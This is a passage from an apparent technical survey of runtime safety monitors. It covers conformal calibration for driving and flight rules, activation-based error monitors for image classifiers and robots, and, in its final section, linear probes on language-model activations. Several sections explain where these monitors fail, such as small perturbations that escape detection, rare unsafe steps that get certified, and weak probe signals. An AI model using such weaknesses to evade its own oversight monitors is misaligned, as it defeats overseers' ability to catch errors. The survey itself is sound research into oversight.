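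They tested it on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 m for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs and α = 0.05, the margin was large enough in 96 of 100 test runs. They also tested it on two learned controllers that steer a simulated car round a long bend, each with two rules and 200 calibration runs. The margin was large enough in 92 to 98 of 100 test runs. The lowest figure is below the 95% target, but chance could explain the difference.

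The paper also reports that in 98% to 100% of test runs, the system satisfied the rule if the monitor had certified it. This figure includes runs that got no certificate, so it does not show what share of unsafe runs the monitor certified.

Their "indirect" method calculates a margin for every future step, so engineers can see when a violation might occur and which part of the rule is at risk. To cover all 200 steps together, it divides the 5% among them, leaving 0.025% for each. The rank for the F-16 is then 5,680 out of 5,680, so the margin at each step is the largest error in the calibration data. The car simulations had too few runs for this method. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) avoids the division by scaling the errors at different steps to a similar size and using only the largest error from each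 run as that run's score.

### One calibration for many rules

In the direct method, engineers have to recalculate the margin whenever the rule changes. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that can cover a whole family of rules with one calibration. The monitor has to work from images alone, without access to the true positions and speeds.

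An encoder network compresses the last four images into 128 numbers and uses them to estimate the robustness values of 70 basic formulas. The formulas are based on seven measured margins, such as the clearance in front and the margin to the speed limit. For each margin, they express whether the condition held always, or at least once, over the last 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps, which gives 7 × 2 × 5 = 70 formulas. All the formulas concern the recent past, so this monitor, unlike the F-16 monitor, does not predict what will happen next.

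Operators can then combine the basic formulas with "and" and "or" in any way. Robustness values combine as before, with the smaller one for "and" and the larger for "or". Both operations are monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers the result, so the combined lower bound is correct whenever all the basic ones are. Suppose the estimates for "the road ahead stayed clear" and "the speed stayed within its limit" are 1.8 and 0.9, and the margin is 0.5 for both. The lower bounds are then 1.3 and 0.4. If both are correct, the smaller of the true values is at least 0.4, which is the lower bound for "and".

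This would fail for "not", which reverses the sign. If a value is at least 0.4, its negation is at most −0.4, but the monitor needs a lower bound. The family therefore excludes "not", and engineers who need a negated condition have to include it among the measured margins.

For calibration, the researchers divide each of the run's 70 overestimates by a fixed scale to make different units comparable, then use the largest result as the run's score. A margin that covers the largest scaled overestimate covers all 70, and also covers every "and/or" combination of the formulas. If the engineers calibrated each formula separately, they would have to divide the 10% among 70 formulas and accept much wider margins.

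Hoxha and colleagues also prove that no smaller set of values would be enough, at least if the decoder is monotone and never magnifies errors. Each basic formula is itself a rule that an operator may ask about, so any sufficient representation must contain enough information to calculate all 70 values. The full history of the seven margins over 17 moments would have 119 values.

The published results use a variant with tighter margins. The researchers store the calibration errors and, for each rule, recalculate the margin from only the basic formulas in that rule. This requires no new data or retraining, but the 90% guarantee applies to each rule separately. A single margin for the whole family would be at least as large.

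### Estimating a window or single moments

Hoxha and colleagues compared this monitor with a "rolling" one that estimates only the seven current margins at each step and stores them. To check whether the road ahead was clear over the last 16 steps, the rolling monitor takes the smallest of 17 stored estimates. Its task is easier to learn, but its error margin has to cover the worst overestimate among all 17, whereas the monitor that estimates the whole window makes one error per formula.

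They tested both on a simulated crossroad with a robot and three pedestrians, using 5,000 runs for training, 1,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. The table shows the results for the rule that the road ahead always stayed clear:

| Steps looked back | Margin, whole window | Steps certified | Margin, rolling | Steps certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 98.9% | 0.21 | 98.6% |
| 4 | 0.39 | 96.7% | 0.38 | 95.8% |
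| 16 | 0.56 | 87.4% | 2.25 | 60.0% |

The rolling monitor has the smaller margin when it looks back one step, but at 16 steps its margin is four times as large. A third monitor used the older approach of dividing the 10% among all the moments. Its margin at 16 steps was 6.68, and it certified only 36.2% of the steps.

The robot satisfied this rule at practically every step, so a monitor that certified everything would have scored almost perfectly. The table therefore shows how often each monitor certifies a safe system, but not whether it would refuse to certify an unsafe one.

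### Rare unsafe steps in the Waymo data

The second test used recordings of real traffic from Waymo, the driverless-car company. Each recording lasts 8.8 seconds, at ten steps per second. The monitors took small overhead views drawn from the recorded data as input, so the test does not cover errors in reading a real camera image. There were 50,000 recordings for training, 1,066 for calibration and 567 for testing.

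Both monitors met the 90% target for every rule. But the result for the rule that the speed margin stayed positive over the last four steps shows how little this can mean. The rule held at 96% of the steps. The whole-window monitor certified 85% of all steps, and 98.5% of its certificates were right. The wrong certificates are 1.5% of 85%, or about 1.3% of all steps. Since only 4% of steps were unsafe, the monitor certified 31.9% of the unsafe ones. For every 1,000 steps, the counts are roughly:

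| | Rule satisfied | Rule violated |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 837 | 13 |
| Not certified | 123 | 27 |

This result is consistent with the guarantee, which allows the lower bound to be too high at 10% of randomly chosen steps. Only 4% of the steps were unsafe, so the guarantee would still have held if the monitor had certified every unsafe step. To limit the misses to one unsafe step in 20 by changing α alone, engineers would need α = 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.2%. With 1,066 calibration runs, the margin would then be the second-largest error in the data.

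Hoxha and colleagues also tested a stricter guarantee that covers whole runs. The score of a calibration run is then its largest overestimate at any step, so with 90% probability all the lower bounds in a new run are correct. The table compares the monitors on the speed rule:

| Monitor | Guarantee covers | Margin | Steps certified | Unsafe steps certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole window | A random step | 2.11 | 85.0% | 31.9% |
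| Rolling | A random step | 2.25 | 71.9% | 10.4% |
| Error divided among moments | A random step | 7.74 | 30.5% | 1.9% |
| Whole window | The whole run | 6.02 | 52.0% | 0% |
| Rolling | The whole run | 5.29 | 46.1% | 0% |

The whole-window monitor certifies more steps than the rolling one under the random-step guarantee, which the paper counts as an advantage. But it also certified three times as many of the unsafe steps under this rule, even though the margins are similar. Someone choosing a monitor for a car should compare the last column before the margins.

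The whole-run guarantee removed the false certificates for every rule in the test, but it left many steps uncertified even though the rules held. When the researchers combined the speed rule with two others, all three held together at 34% of the steps, and both monitors certified practically none of those steps. The guarantee is still an average over runs. It allows errors in one run out of ten, and these may be the runs in which something dangerous happens.

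### Calibrating on unsafe cases

Luo and colleagues instead bound the miss rate. If a situation is going to become unsafe, their monitor must warn with probability at least 1 − ε. They achieve this by calibrating only on examples that did become unsafe. The same approach works for any numerical warning signal, including distances between activations.

Suppose engineers have 30 unsafe examples and a network that gives each situation a safety score. If the monitor stays silent only when a new situation scores as safer than all 30, it misses a new unsafe situation with probability 1/31, or 3.2%. This follows from the same position argument as before, applied only to unsafe cases. In general, a miss rate of ε requires about 1/ε unsafe examples, and Luo and colleagues found that 1.5 times that many were enough to keep false alarms low.

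Conformal prediction can give a 5% guarantee from only 30 unsafe examples because the guarantee averages over calibration sets. If the threshold is set to catch all 30, the average miss rate is 3.2%. But a monitor that misses 5% of unsafe cases has a 21% chance of catching 30 in a row, so about one calibration set in five gives a threshold with a true miss rate above 5%. A guarantee for the particular threshold in use, at 95% confidence, would need 59 unsafe examples even if the monitor caught every one.

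In tests of driver warnings on two sets of real driving data, with 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration, the method kept miss rates within the bound. On one of the datasets, the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. In a test with simulated robot grasps, a target of 5% gave a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 11%. Raising the target to 10% reduced the false-alarm rate to 4%.

They then replaced the safety score for the grasps with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the bound, but the monitor raised an alarm in 90–95% of the safe cases. Engineers therefore have to check the false-alarm rate as well as the guaranteed miss rate.

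Unsafe examples are hard to collect, so it helps to use the same ones to build a classifier and to calibrate it. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a warning system for a small drone that does this with 25 unsafe flights. Adding safe flights reduced false alarms without weakening the guarantee on misses.

This kind of guarantee remains valid if unsafe situations become more or less frequent, because the calibration ignores safe ones, but not if the unsafe situations change in kind. It also covers only the average miss rate across all unsafe situations, so a rate of 5% overall might be 1% in dry weather and 40% in rain. Engineers can calibrate separately for rain, but they need at least 19 unsafe examples in rain for a 5% guarantee.

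### When conditions change

In their tests on recorded driving, Luo et al. and Hoxha et al. both split the data at random into calibration and test sets. This makes the runs exchangeable almost by design, so the results don't show how well the monitors would work in a new city or season.

Zhao and colleagues offer a guarantee for changes of limited size. One of their measures of change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. If an event has a probability of 95% in calibration and the distance is at most 0.05, its probability in operation is at least 90%. Engineers can therefore keep a 90% guarantee by calibrating for 95%. For a distance of at most d, the rank becomes

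⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + d)⌉

With 1,000 runs, α = 0.1 and d = 0.05, the margin is the 951st smallest score instead of the 901st. If d reaches α, the required rank exceeds n no matter how many runs are collected, so the margin is infinite and the monitor cannot certify anything.

The first test of this used simulated F-16 flights, with slightly more artificial noise than in the calibration flights. The target was 80%, and the estimated distance was 0.142. Over 50 repetitions, only the robust version of the direct method reached the target. In a second simulation, a robot arm moved a box whose starting position had shifted by 1 cm in each of two directions. This shift gives a distance of almost 0.1 between the old and new starting positions. The guarantee needs only a bound on the distance between the error scores, which was smaller, at an estimated 0.051.

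The method's weakness is that d is hard to know. Zhao and colleagues estimated it for the robot arm from 800 runs under each set of conditions, but engineers with 800 runs from the new conditions could recalibrate instead. The researchers say they made these estimates to validate the method, and that in practice engineers would choose d. The guarantee therefore depends on how well they choose it.

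*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) extends this approach to rules about space as well as time. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses it to trigger a safety override, which takes control when the worst robustness value within the widened bounds becomes negative.

When engineers know how the conditions have changed, they can reweight the calibration data. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) estimates how much more or less likely each kind of run is in operation than in calibration. For example, if 10% of the calibration runs were in rain but half of the runs in operation are, each rainy run gets a weight of 5 and each dry run a weight of 0.56. This assumes that rain affects the network in the same way as before and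 that the calibration data includes enough rainy runs, so reweighting can't correct for a condition, such as snow, that the data never included.

### Thresholds that adapt during operation

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, does not require exchangeability at all. It corrects the margin after every error instead. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, give the rule as

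αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + γ(α − eₖ)

Here α is the target error rate, αₖ is the rate the monitor uses to set its margin at step k, and γ is the step size. The value eₖ is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each error lowers αₖ by 0.009, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes balance when one step in ten is an error.

The proof adds up the changes in αₖ over T steps, which shows that the average error rate differs from α by (α₀ − α_T)/(γT), where α₀ is the starting value. The numerator stays small because αₖ can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. When αₖ is below 0, the margin covers every possible error, so no step counts as an error and αₖ rises. When αₖ is above 1, every step counts as an error and αₖ falls. The difference therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the data.

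This guarantee covers only the long-run error rate, so errors can cluster. A car could meet a 10% target while making no errors on the motorway and many at junctions. The rule also requires the true value after each step, which a camera-based monitor doesn't have unless another sensor provides it.

Wu and colleagues add that the rule makes the same correction after a near miss as after a catastrophe. They replace eₖ with eₖ(1 + βc), where c is the severity of the violation on a scale from 0 to 1 and β sets how much severity counts. With β = 4, an error with a severity of 0.5 counts as 3 instead of 1, and αₖ falls by 0.029 instead of 0.009. This bounds the average severity as well as the error rate, provided the controller can always find an action that the margin permits. In their experiments, both were consistently lower than with the standard rule. But the correction still comes after the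 harm, so it can't prevent the first serious violation.

In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) apply an adaptive threshold to robots controlled by a network that takes camera images and written instructions as input. An alarm can be false only if the robot succeeds, so they adjust the threshold only after successful runs. After 1,000 successes, the false-alarm rate over those runs is within about two percentage points of the target. The bound doesn't cover missed failures.

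Adjusting the threshold also can't make the monitor better at scoring failed runs above successful ones. On recorded runs of real robots, a monitor trained on one task gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one in 62% of comparisons. After the robot switched to a new task or a new version of its network, the figure was 54%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Lowering the threshold to catch more failures then adds almost as many false alarms. Jadhav and colleagues therefore also refit the monitor's last layer after every run, using the outcome as a label, which raised the figure to 66%. The refit has no guarantee on missed failures either, and the monitor can learn what failure looks like on a new task only after the robot has failed at it.

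## Experiments on vision and robot monitors

Calibration can set a monitor's threshold well, but the monitor is still limited by the signal it reads. Experiments are needed to measure how much a network's activations indicate about its mistakes. Researchers have run most of these experiments on image classifiers and, more recently, on robots.

### On/off patterns

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that records only whether each ReLU neuron in a late layer is on (above zero) or off. Three neurons with values of 0.4, 0 and 1.2, for example, give the pattern 101. After training, a program runs the training images through the network again and stores the patterns of the correctly classified images by class. During operation, if the network classifies a new image as a stop sign, the monitor checks the image's pattern against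 the stored stop-sign patterns and raises an alarm if it is not among them.

The program stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one neuron at each step, follows one branch for "on" and another for "off", and merges branches that lead to the same answers. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the diagram contains. The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for larger layers the researchers monitor only the neurons with the most influence on the predicted class.

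A layer of 40 neurons has about 1.1 trillion possible patterns, far more than any training set can cover, and many harmless images produce a pattern not seen in training. The monitor therefore also accepts patterns within a chosen Hamming distance of a stored one. The Hamming distance is the number of neurons on which two patterns differ, so a distance of 1 around 001 adds 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons and a distance of 2, the monitor accepts 821 patterns for a single stored one.

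They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a network that misclassified 1.19% of the validation images:

| Distance allowed | Images with an alarm | Alarms that were real errors | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.7% | 16% |

The last column is calculated from the others. At distance 0, 7.66% × 10.7% = 0.82% of all images were both flagged and misclassified, which is 69% of the 1.19% that the network got wrong. In every 10,000 images, the network makes 119 errors. The strictest monitor catches 82 of them and raises 684 false alarms, while the most permissive catches 19 and raises 41.

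Cheng and colleagues point out that at distance 2 the monitor raises no alarm on 99.4% of the images, and almost a third of its alarms flag actual errors. But it misses 100 of the 119 errors. All three settings are much better than chance, since random alarms on 7.66% of the images would catch only 7.66% of the errors. The right distance depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

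A second test used German road signs and monitored only the stop-sign class. Raising the distance from 0 to 3 reduced the alarm rate from 32.9% to 4.6% and increased the share of alarms that flagged real errors from 10.1% to 54.5%. The published percentages match a sample of 240 images, in which false alarms fell from 71 to 5 and errors caught fell from 8 to 6. This is a much better trade-off than on MNIST, but it is based on very few errors.

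The 2018 paper also claims a "sure guarantee" that whenever the monitor raises an alarm, the pattern is outside the stored region. This is true by construction, but the guarantee doesn't cover whether the network is wrong. Even at distance 2, the network was right in two-thirds of the flagged cases.

### From patterns to boxes

An on/off pattern treats a neuron at 0.01 the same as one at 50. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) instead recorded the range of each neuron's values, as the Audi researchers did for their conditional proofs. They divided each class into clusters of similar points and used the ranges within each cluster to form a box. The monitor checks only the boxes for the class that the network predicts, so if the network classifies an image as a car but its activations fall only in a box for lorries, the monitor rejects the prediction.

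Boxes are much faster to check than binary decision diagrams of on/off patterns. For 10,000 digits, the box monitor took 2 seconds to check four layers, while the pattern monitor took 17 seconds to check one. The pattern monitor also ran out of memory when it had to cover all 84 neurons in a layer. Building the boxes took 8 seconds, compared with 48 for the patterns, but the boxes also required clustering the training data, which took more than two and a half minutes.

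The researchers trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and used the remaining classes as novel inputs. They compared the boxes with a threshold on the network's confidence. The threshold did poorly when the network was trained on only a few classes. In one test, a network trained on three kinds of clothing often classified items of a fourth kind with almost full confidence, so even a threshold of 0.9 or 0.99 could not reliably separate them from the known kinds.

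Henzinger and colleagues also tried octagons, which add limits on how each pair of neurons can vary together. Limits like these made some of the Audi proofs possible, but they helped much less with monitoring, where reading extra layers was more useful than describing a single layer more tightly. Boxes in four layers detected more novel digits than octagons in one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

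### Small changes and false alarms

These monitors did well on standard image datasets but raised too many false alarms in a test on a laboratory race track. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, attributes the false alarms to small variations, such as changes in daylight, that the training images only partly covered.

Cheng's solution uses formal verification to build the monitor. For each training image, a program calculates the range of values each monitored neuron could take if every pixel value changed by at most a small amount Δ. The monitor records this range instead of a single value. For example, if a neuron has a value of 0.2 for the image itself but could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.35, the monitor records 0.1 to 0.35. In the on/off version, a neuron that could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3 might be on or off, so the monitor accepts both.

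This guarantees that an image never causes an alarm if each of its pixels is within Δ of the same pixel in some training image. On the race track, the false-alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. At ten images a second, that is about 45 false alarms an hour instead of 223. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, though Cheng gives no detection rates. Some other monitors in the experiment had no false alarms, but they hardly ever raised an alarm at all.

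The monitor is guaranteed not to raise a warning when an input differs from a training image by less than Δ, even if the network misclassifies that input. Many deliberate attacks change an image too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the network misclassify it. The monitor will miss any such attack that changes a training image by less than Δ. Engineers who use it therefore need separate evidence that the network's output is stable under changes of that size.

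### Boxes around mistakes

Most of these monitors learn only from images that the network classified correctly. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) also draws boxes around the activations of misclassified training images. The monitor accepts a prediction if the new input's activations fall only in a "correct" box, reports "uncertain" if they fall in both a "correct" box and a "mistake" box, and rejects the prediction otherwise.

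In a small worked example, the correctly classified images of one class form two clusters. The first neuron's value ranges from 0.078 to 0.222 in one cluster and from 0.69 to 0.79 in the other. For the misclassified images, it ranges from 0.289 to 0.389. A single box around all the correct images would also contain the misclassified ones, and the monitor would return "uncertain" for them. With one box per cluster, the overlap disappears and the monitor can reject the misclassified images. Frequent "uncertain" verdicts therefore indicate either that the boxes are too large or that the network itself does not separate correct from misclassified images.

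The main test combined 10,000 handwritten digits with 10,000 pictures of clothing, which the monitor was supposed to reject. The monitor raised few false alarms on the digits but accepted many of the clothing pictures when the boxes were large. Smaller boxes reduced these misses, but Wu and colleagues warn that a box can become so small that it contains only one training image and no longer generalises.

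The network in this test classified 99.76% of its training images correctly, which left only about 144 mistakes, an average of 14 per class, for building the "mistake" boxes. A more accurate network would leave even fewer mistakes for building them.

A simpler option is to leave the misclassified images out of the boxes, as the 2018 and 2019 monitors did. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect across 54 tests. Leaving out these images slightly raised the average recall, the share of errors that the monitor caught, from 0.75 to 0.77. The precision, the share of alarms that were real errors, stayed at about 0.68.

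### Novelty or error

The digit experiments define success differently. In the 2018 test, the monitor had to detect digits that the network misclassified, while in the 2021 test it mainly had to detect images of clothing. Guérin and colleagues argue that only errors matter for safety, and that researchers adopted novelty as a substitute for errors because they assumed a network works well on anything that resembles its training data.

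One of their objections is that novelty has no clear boundary. They brightened images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, in steps. The network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% at the second level of brightness, 55.2% at the third and 37.9% at the fourth. These figures don't show where "unusual" begins, so whoever builds the test has to choose.

Even with an agreed boundary, novelty and error do not coincide. Suppose a test contains 10,000 original images and 10,000 at the third level of brightness, and a perfect novelty detector rejects every brightened image and no others. The accuracies above then give these counts:

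| | Network wrong | Network right |
|---|---|---|
| Brightened (all rejected) | 4,480 | 5,520 |
| Original (all accepted) | 630 | 9,370 |

The detector makes no mistakes on its own task, but when it is used to detect the network's errors, it misses 12% of them and more than half of its alarms are false.

Guérin and colleagues ran this kind of test on three image datasets with two types of network, using new kinds of object, altered images and deliberate attacks as the novel inputs. New kinds of object should suit a novelty detector best, because the network has no correct answer for them, so every alarm they trigger is correct. But the network also made errors on familiar images, which a perfect novelty detector doesn't flag, and in most of the tests with new objects such a detector missed more than 7% of all errors. The results for altered images and attacks were worse.

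The choice of target also changed the ranking of real monitors. Among six methods, the box monitor from *Outside the Box* clearly had the highest recall when the researchers counted errors, but not when they counted novel inputs. ReAct, which caps unusually high activations before calculating a score, helped mainly when they counted errors. A developer who relies on published novelty scores could therefore choose the wrong monitor for detecting errors.

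Later work on monitors that read a network's activations or outputs has largely followed this argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, counts only errors and notes that the training data, which novelty tests treat as safe, usually includes images that the network gets wrong. Dario and colleagues go further by reserving the name "OOD monitor" for monitors that read only the input or its metadata. "OOD" stands for "out-of-distribution", the usual term for inputs unlike the training data. Unusual activations may come from an unusual image or from a misreading of an ordinary one, and a monitor that reads only the activations cannot distinguish the two cases.

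There is still a case for novelty monitors, because they can reject an image before the network processes it and engineers can build them without knowing the correct output for each image. Researchers can count errors only on labelled images, so a good score on an error test applies only to the conditions the test includes. Guérin and colleagues themselves recommend adding novel images to error tests, which few studies did at the time.

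### Rankings of driving monitors

Counting errors still gives harmless and dangerous mistakes the same weight. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) instead compares monitors by how well they prevent hazardous misreadings of the scene and ignore benign ones. It uses three measures that Guérin and colleagues developed in separate work. Safety gain measures the danger a monitor removes, residual hazard measures the danger that remains, and availability cost measures the safe operation lost because of the monitor.

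A different type of monitor did best on each measure. Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, had the highest safety gain, and monitors based on neural networks reduced residual hazard the most. The study's own monitor, which uses readable fuzzy-logic rules, stood out for its low availability cost. In one comparison, it scored 0.03 on this measure, while a neural-network monitor scored 0.77.

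In the same comparison, the safety gain and the residual hazard of both monitors were below 0.005, which suggests that dangerous misreadings were rare in the data. A monitor with a cost of 0.77 would be unusable in a car, however much it improved safety. But a low cost is easy to achieve, because a monitor that never raises an alarm has a cost of zero. According to the study, its results partly support an earlier finding that monitors checking a network's inputs may be no better than random ones.

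The three runway monitors that Dario and colleagues combined point the same way, since together they did only slightly better than random rejection.

A second sensor could provide information that the network lacks, but *TRIM* (2026) notes that installing one only for monitoring is not always cost-effective in production vehicles. Its monitor instead uses activation statistics over time from a network that detects objects in lidar data. This builds on a finding by Rahman and colleagues that such statistics are a useful sign of how well a detector is working.

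### A robot that fails on ordinary images

In robotics, the difference between novelty and error is even larger, because a robot can recover after misreading an image and can fail without misreading any. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. They ran it on five simulated tasks, with 100 episodes for each type of image.

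The robot succeeded in 57 of 100 episodes with unchanged images, but in only 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the view. With changed colours, it succeeded in all 100, which is surprising because the same starting positions led to 43 failures with normal colours. Taken at face value, this result means that every alarm about the unusual colours would have been false, and that a monitor that detected only unusual images would have missed all 43 failures with unchanged images.

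Mahato and Ren therefore trained probes, small classifiers that each read one property from a network's activations, to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. The training episodes contained the black rectangle. In failed episodes of this type, the best probe gave a step from the last 15 before the failure a higher score than an earlier step in 97.2% of comparisons. A monitor that measured how much the robot's actions changed when the image shifted slightly reached 49.6%, no better than guessing.

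A monitor with such a high figure can still raise many false alarms, because only a few steps come just before a failure. Suppose a 500-step episode ends in failure, and the monitor flags the last 15 steps and 5% of the others. It flags 24 harmless steps, so most of its alarms are false. Mahato and Ren set the threshold from runs with unchanged images, and even in those runs the best probe raised 3.32 new warnings per episode. Some of these warnings may have been right, since the robot also fails with unchanged images, but an operator would probably soon ignore them.

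The 97.2% figure also does not show that the probe can predict failures in new episodes. The training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may partly have recognised episodes from its training. With the camera image shifted instead of covered, the figure dropped to 68.9%. This is still better than chance, which suggests that the probe does not simply detect the black rectangle. But it might be responding to poor image quality in general, or to how far the task has progressed.

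The labels are uncertain too. The researchers used simple rules to mark when a failure began, for example when the robot made too little progress towards an object over 25 steps, and nobody checked these times by hand. If no rule applied, they used the end of the episode, which may come long after the last point at which the robot could have recovered. A probe trained on such labels might warn too late for any fallback to help.

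### Rules written as reference images

Another option is to monitor a specific event, such as "the gripper is holding the cup", rather than novelty or errors in general. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, let engineers define the event with pictures. An encoder, usually a network that someone else has already trained, turns each reference picture into a point called an embedding. During operation it does the same with every camera image. The event counts as present if the distance from the current point z to the nearest reference point g is small enough:

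min d(z, g) ≤ ε

Engineers choose the distance measure d to suit the encoder and set the threshold ε from labelled data. They can combine such conditions with temporal logic operators, as in "the gripper holds the cup until it is above the tray".

Subtracting the distance from ε also gives a robustness value. In an example from the paper, the reference pictures show an object that the robot has not yet grasped, and ε is 0.409. Over four frames, the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the robustness values are 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. The rule "the object is never grasped" fails at the fourth frame, where the gripper has closed around the object.

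Reference pictures avoid training a separate detector for every new concept, but they inherit any weakness of the encoder. If the encoder places two different situations close together, no value of ε can separate them.

The first test used a simulated car on a small map, where the true position was always known. The researchers scored the monitor with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 only if there are no false alarms and no misses. The F1 scores were 0.85 for reaching a goal, 0.80 for detecting an obstacle zone and 0.85 for a rule that combined the two. The monitor also agreed with the true position in at least 96.5% of frames. However, the published precision and recall imply that the car was at the goal in only about 5% of frames, so a monitor that never reported the goal would have agreed in about 95%.

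A conformal threshold, designed to catch every true case in 90% of runs, raised recall for the goal from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. For the obstacle zone, it made almost no difference, lowering recall from 0.94 to 0.92.

Whether higher recall is safer depends on the event. Missing an obstacle is more dangerous than falsely reporting one, but falsely reporting that a goal has been reached may be worse than missing it, because the robot might stop or move on before it has finished. A threshold that guarantees recall does not limit such false reports.

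### Simulated robot arms

The next tests used three simulated tasks for robot arms. Kapoor and colleagues compared their method with two monitors that learn what successful runs look like and flag departures from them. PCA-kmeans measures the distance to the nearest cluster of embeddings from successful runs, while logpZO estimates how typical an embedding is of those runs. The table shows the F1 scores:

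| Task | Reference images, best-F1 threshold | Reference images, conformal threshold | logpZO | PCA-kmeans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Sorting blocks | 0.593 | 0.556 | 0.534 | 0.585 |
| Picking and placing | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.992 | 0.815 |
| Average | 0.817 | 0.789 | 0.790 | 0.751 |

Reference images had the best average, but they beat logpZO by only 0.027, and that lead disappeared with the conformal threshold. On the picking task, logpZO was better. None of the monitors did well on the sorting task, where the robot pushes blocks into boxes of the same colour.

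The monitors also used different information. An engineer must supply the reference pictures for each event, whereas the other two methods need only examples of success. The extra work has an advantage that F1 doesn't measure, which is that each alarm refers to a particular event that an operator can compare with a picture.

### Real robot episodes

The last tests used DROID, a large collection of recordings of real robots. Five episodes consisted of several phases, such as moving one object and then another. For comparison, the researchers gave individual frames to Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from 2024 that reads images and text, and asked whether the robot had completed the phase. The scores are again F1:

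| Episode | Phases | Reference images | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object to paper | 2 | 0.968 | 0.493 |
| Tap to spoon | 2 | 0.839 | 0.292 |
| Chain of four actions | 4 | 0.531 | 0.585 |
| White cloth to blue cloth | 3 | 0.884 | 0.335 |
| Bottles to stove | 3 | 0.844 | 0.244 |
| Average | | 0.813 | 0.390 |

Reference images did much better on average, but five episodes are a small sample, and the comparison was uneven. The encoder came from a video model trained on DROID itself, while the language model was a general one with only two billion parameters. Even so, the language model scored higher on the longest episode. Much stronger language models now exist, and this result is weak evidence of how they would compare.

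The reference-image monitor identified the order of the phases correctly in four of the five episodes. It failed on the tap-and-spoon episode, where the embeddings of the two phases were too close together. The language model identified the order correctly in that episode, but in only two of the five overall.

In a further test on 15 other episodes, the monitor had to detect when the gripper was holding an object and when it had released it. An open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go. Because of this overlap, the "release" condition had a precision of only 0.162, despite a recall of 1.000, and it agreed with the correct answer in 16.3% of frames. These figures imply that the monitor reported a release in practically every frame.

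Kapoor and colleagues note that the monitor nonetheless identified the correct order, holding and then releasing, in all 15 episodes. But every episode contained a real grasp followed by a release, and the rule required only one "holding" frame and a later "release" frame. If the monitor reports a release in almost every frame, it satisfies the rule as soon as it detects a grasp. A fair test would also need episodes in which the robot never lets go.

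The correct answers in this test came from the gripper's position readings, so an ordinary monitor could have checked the same rule without any images. Reference images are more useful for events that no sensor measures directly, such as a cloth lying flat. For those events, people have to label the frames used to set the threshold, and the encoder has to place images of flat and folded cloth far enough apart for the threshold to separate them.

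## Experiments on monitors that read language-model activations

A robot's gripper has a position sensor, but no sensor measures whether a conversation is dangerous or whether a language model's answer is a lie. Developers instead train probes on the model's activations, as Mahato and Ren did for a robot's network. They can also have a second language model read the text, so a probe is worth using only if it uses less compute than the second model or catches errors that model misses.

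### From activations to an alarm

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it computes a list of activations h for every token, often several thousand numbers long. A linear probe reduces this list to one score:

z = w · h + b

Training on labelled examples sets the probe's weights w and constant b. The last layer of a guardrail classifier computes the same kind of weighted sum, and Kezins and colleagues tried to prove properties of whole regions there. Probe studies instead measure errors on examples.

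The monitor then combines all the token scores into one number and compares it with a threshold. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of 20 tokens that score 4 each, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.9, which looks harmless. The highest score is 4, but a monitor that uses the highest score can also react to a single odd token in a harmless text. A compromise is to average over a short sliding window and take the highest of those averages. An "attention probe" learns during training how much weight to give each token.

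A probe needs little extra computation because the language model has already computed h to produce its answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

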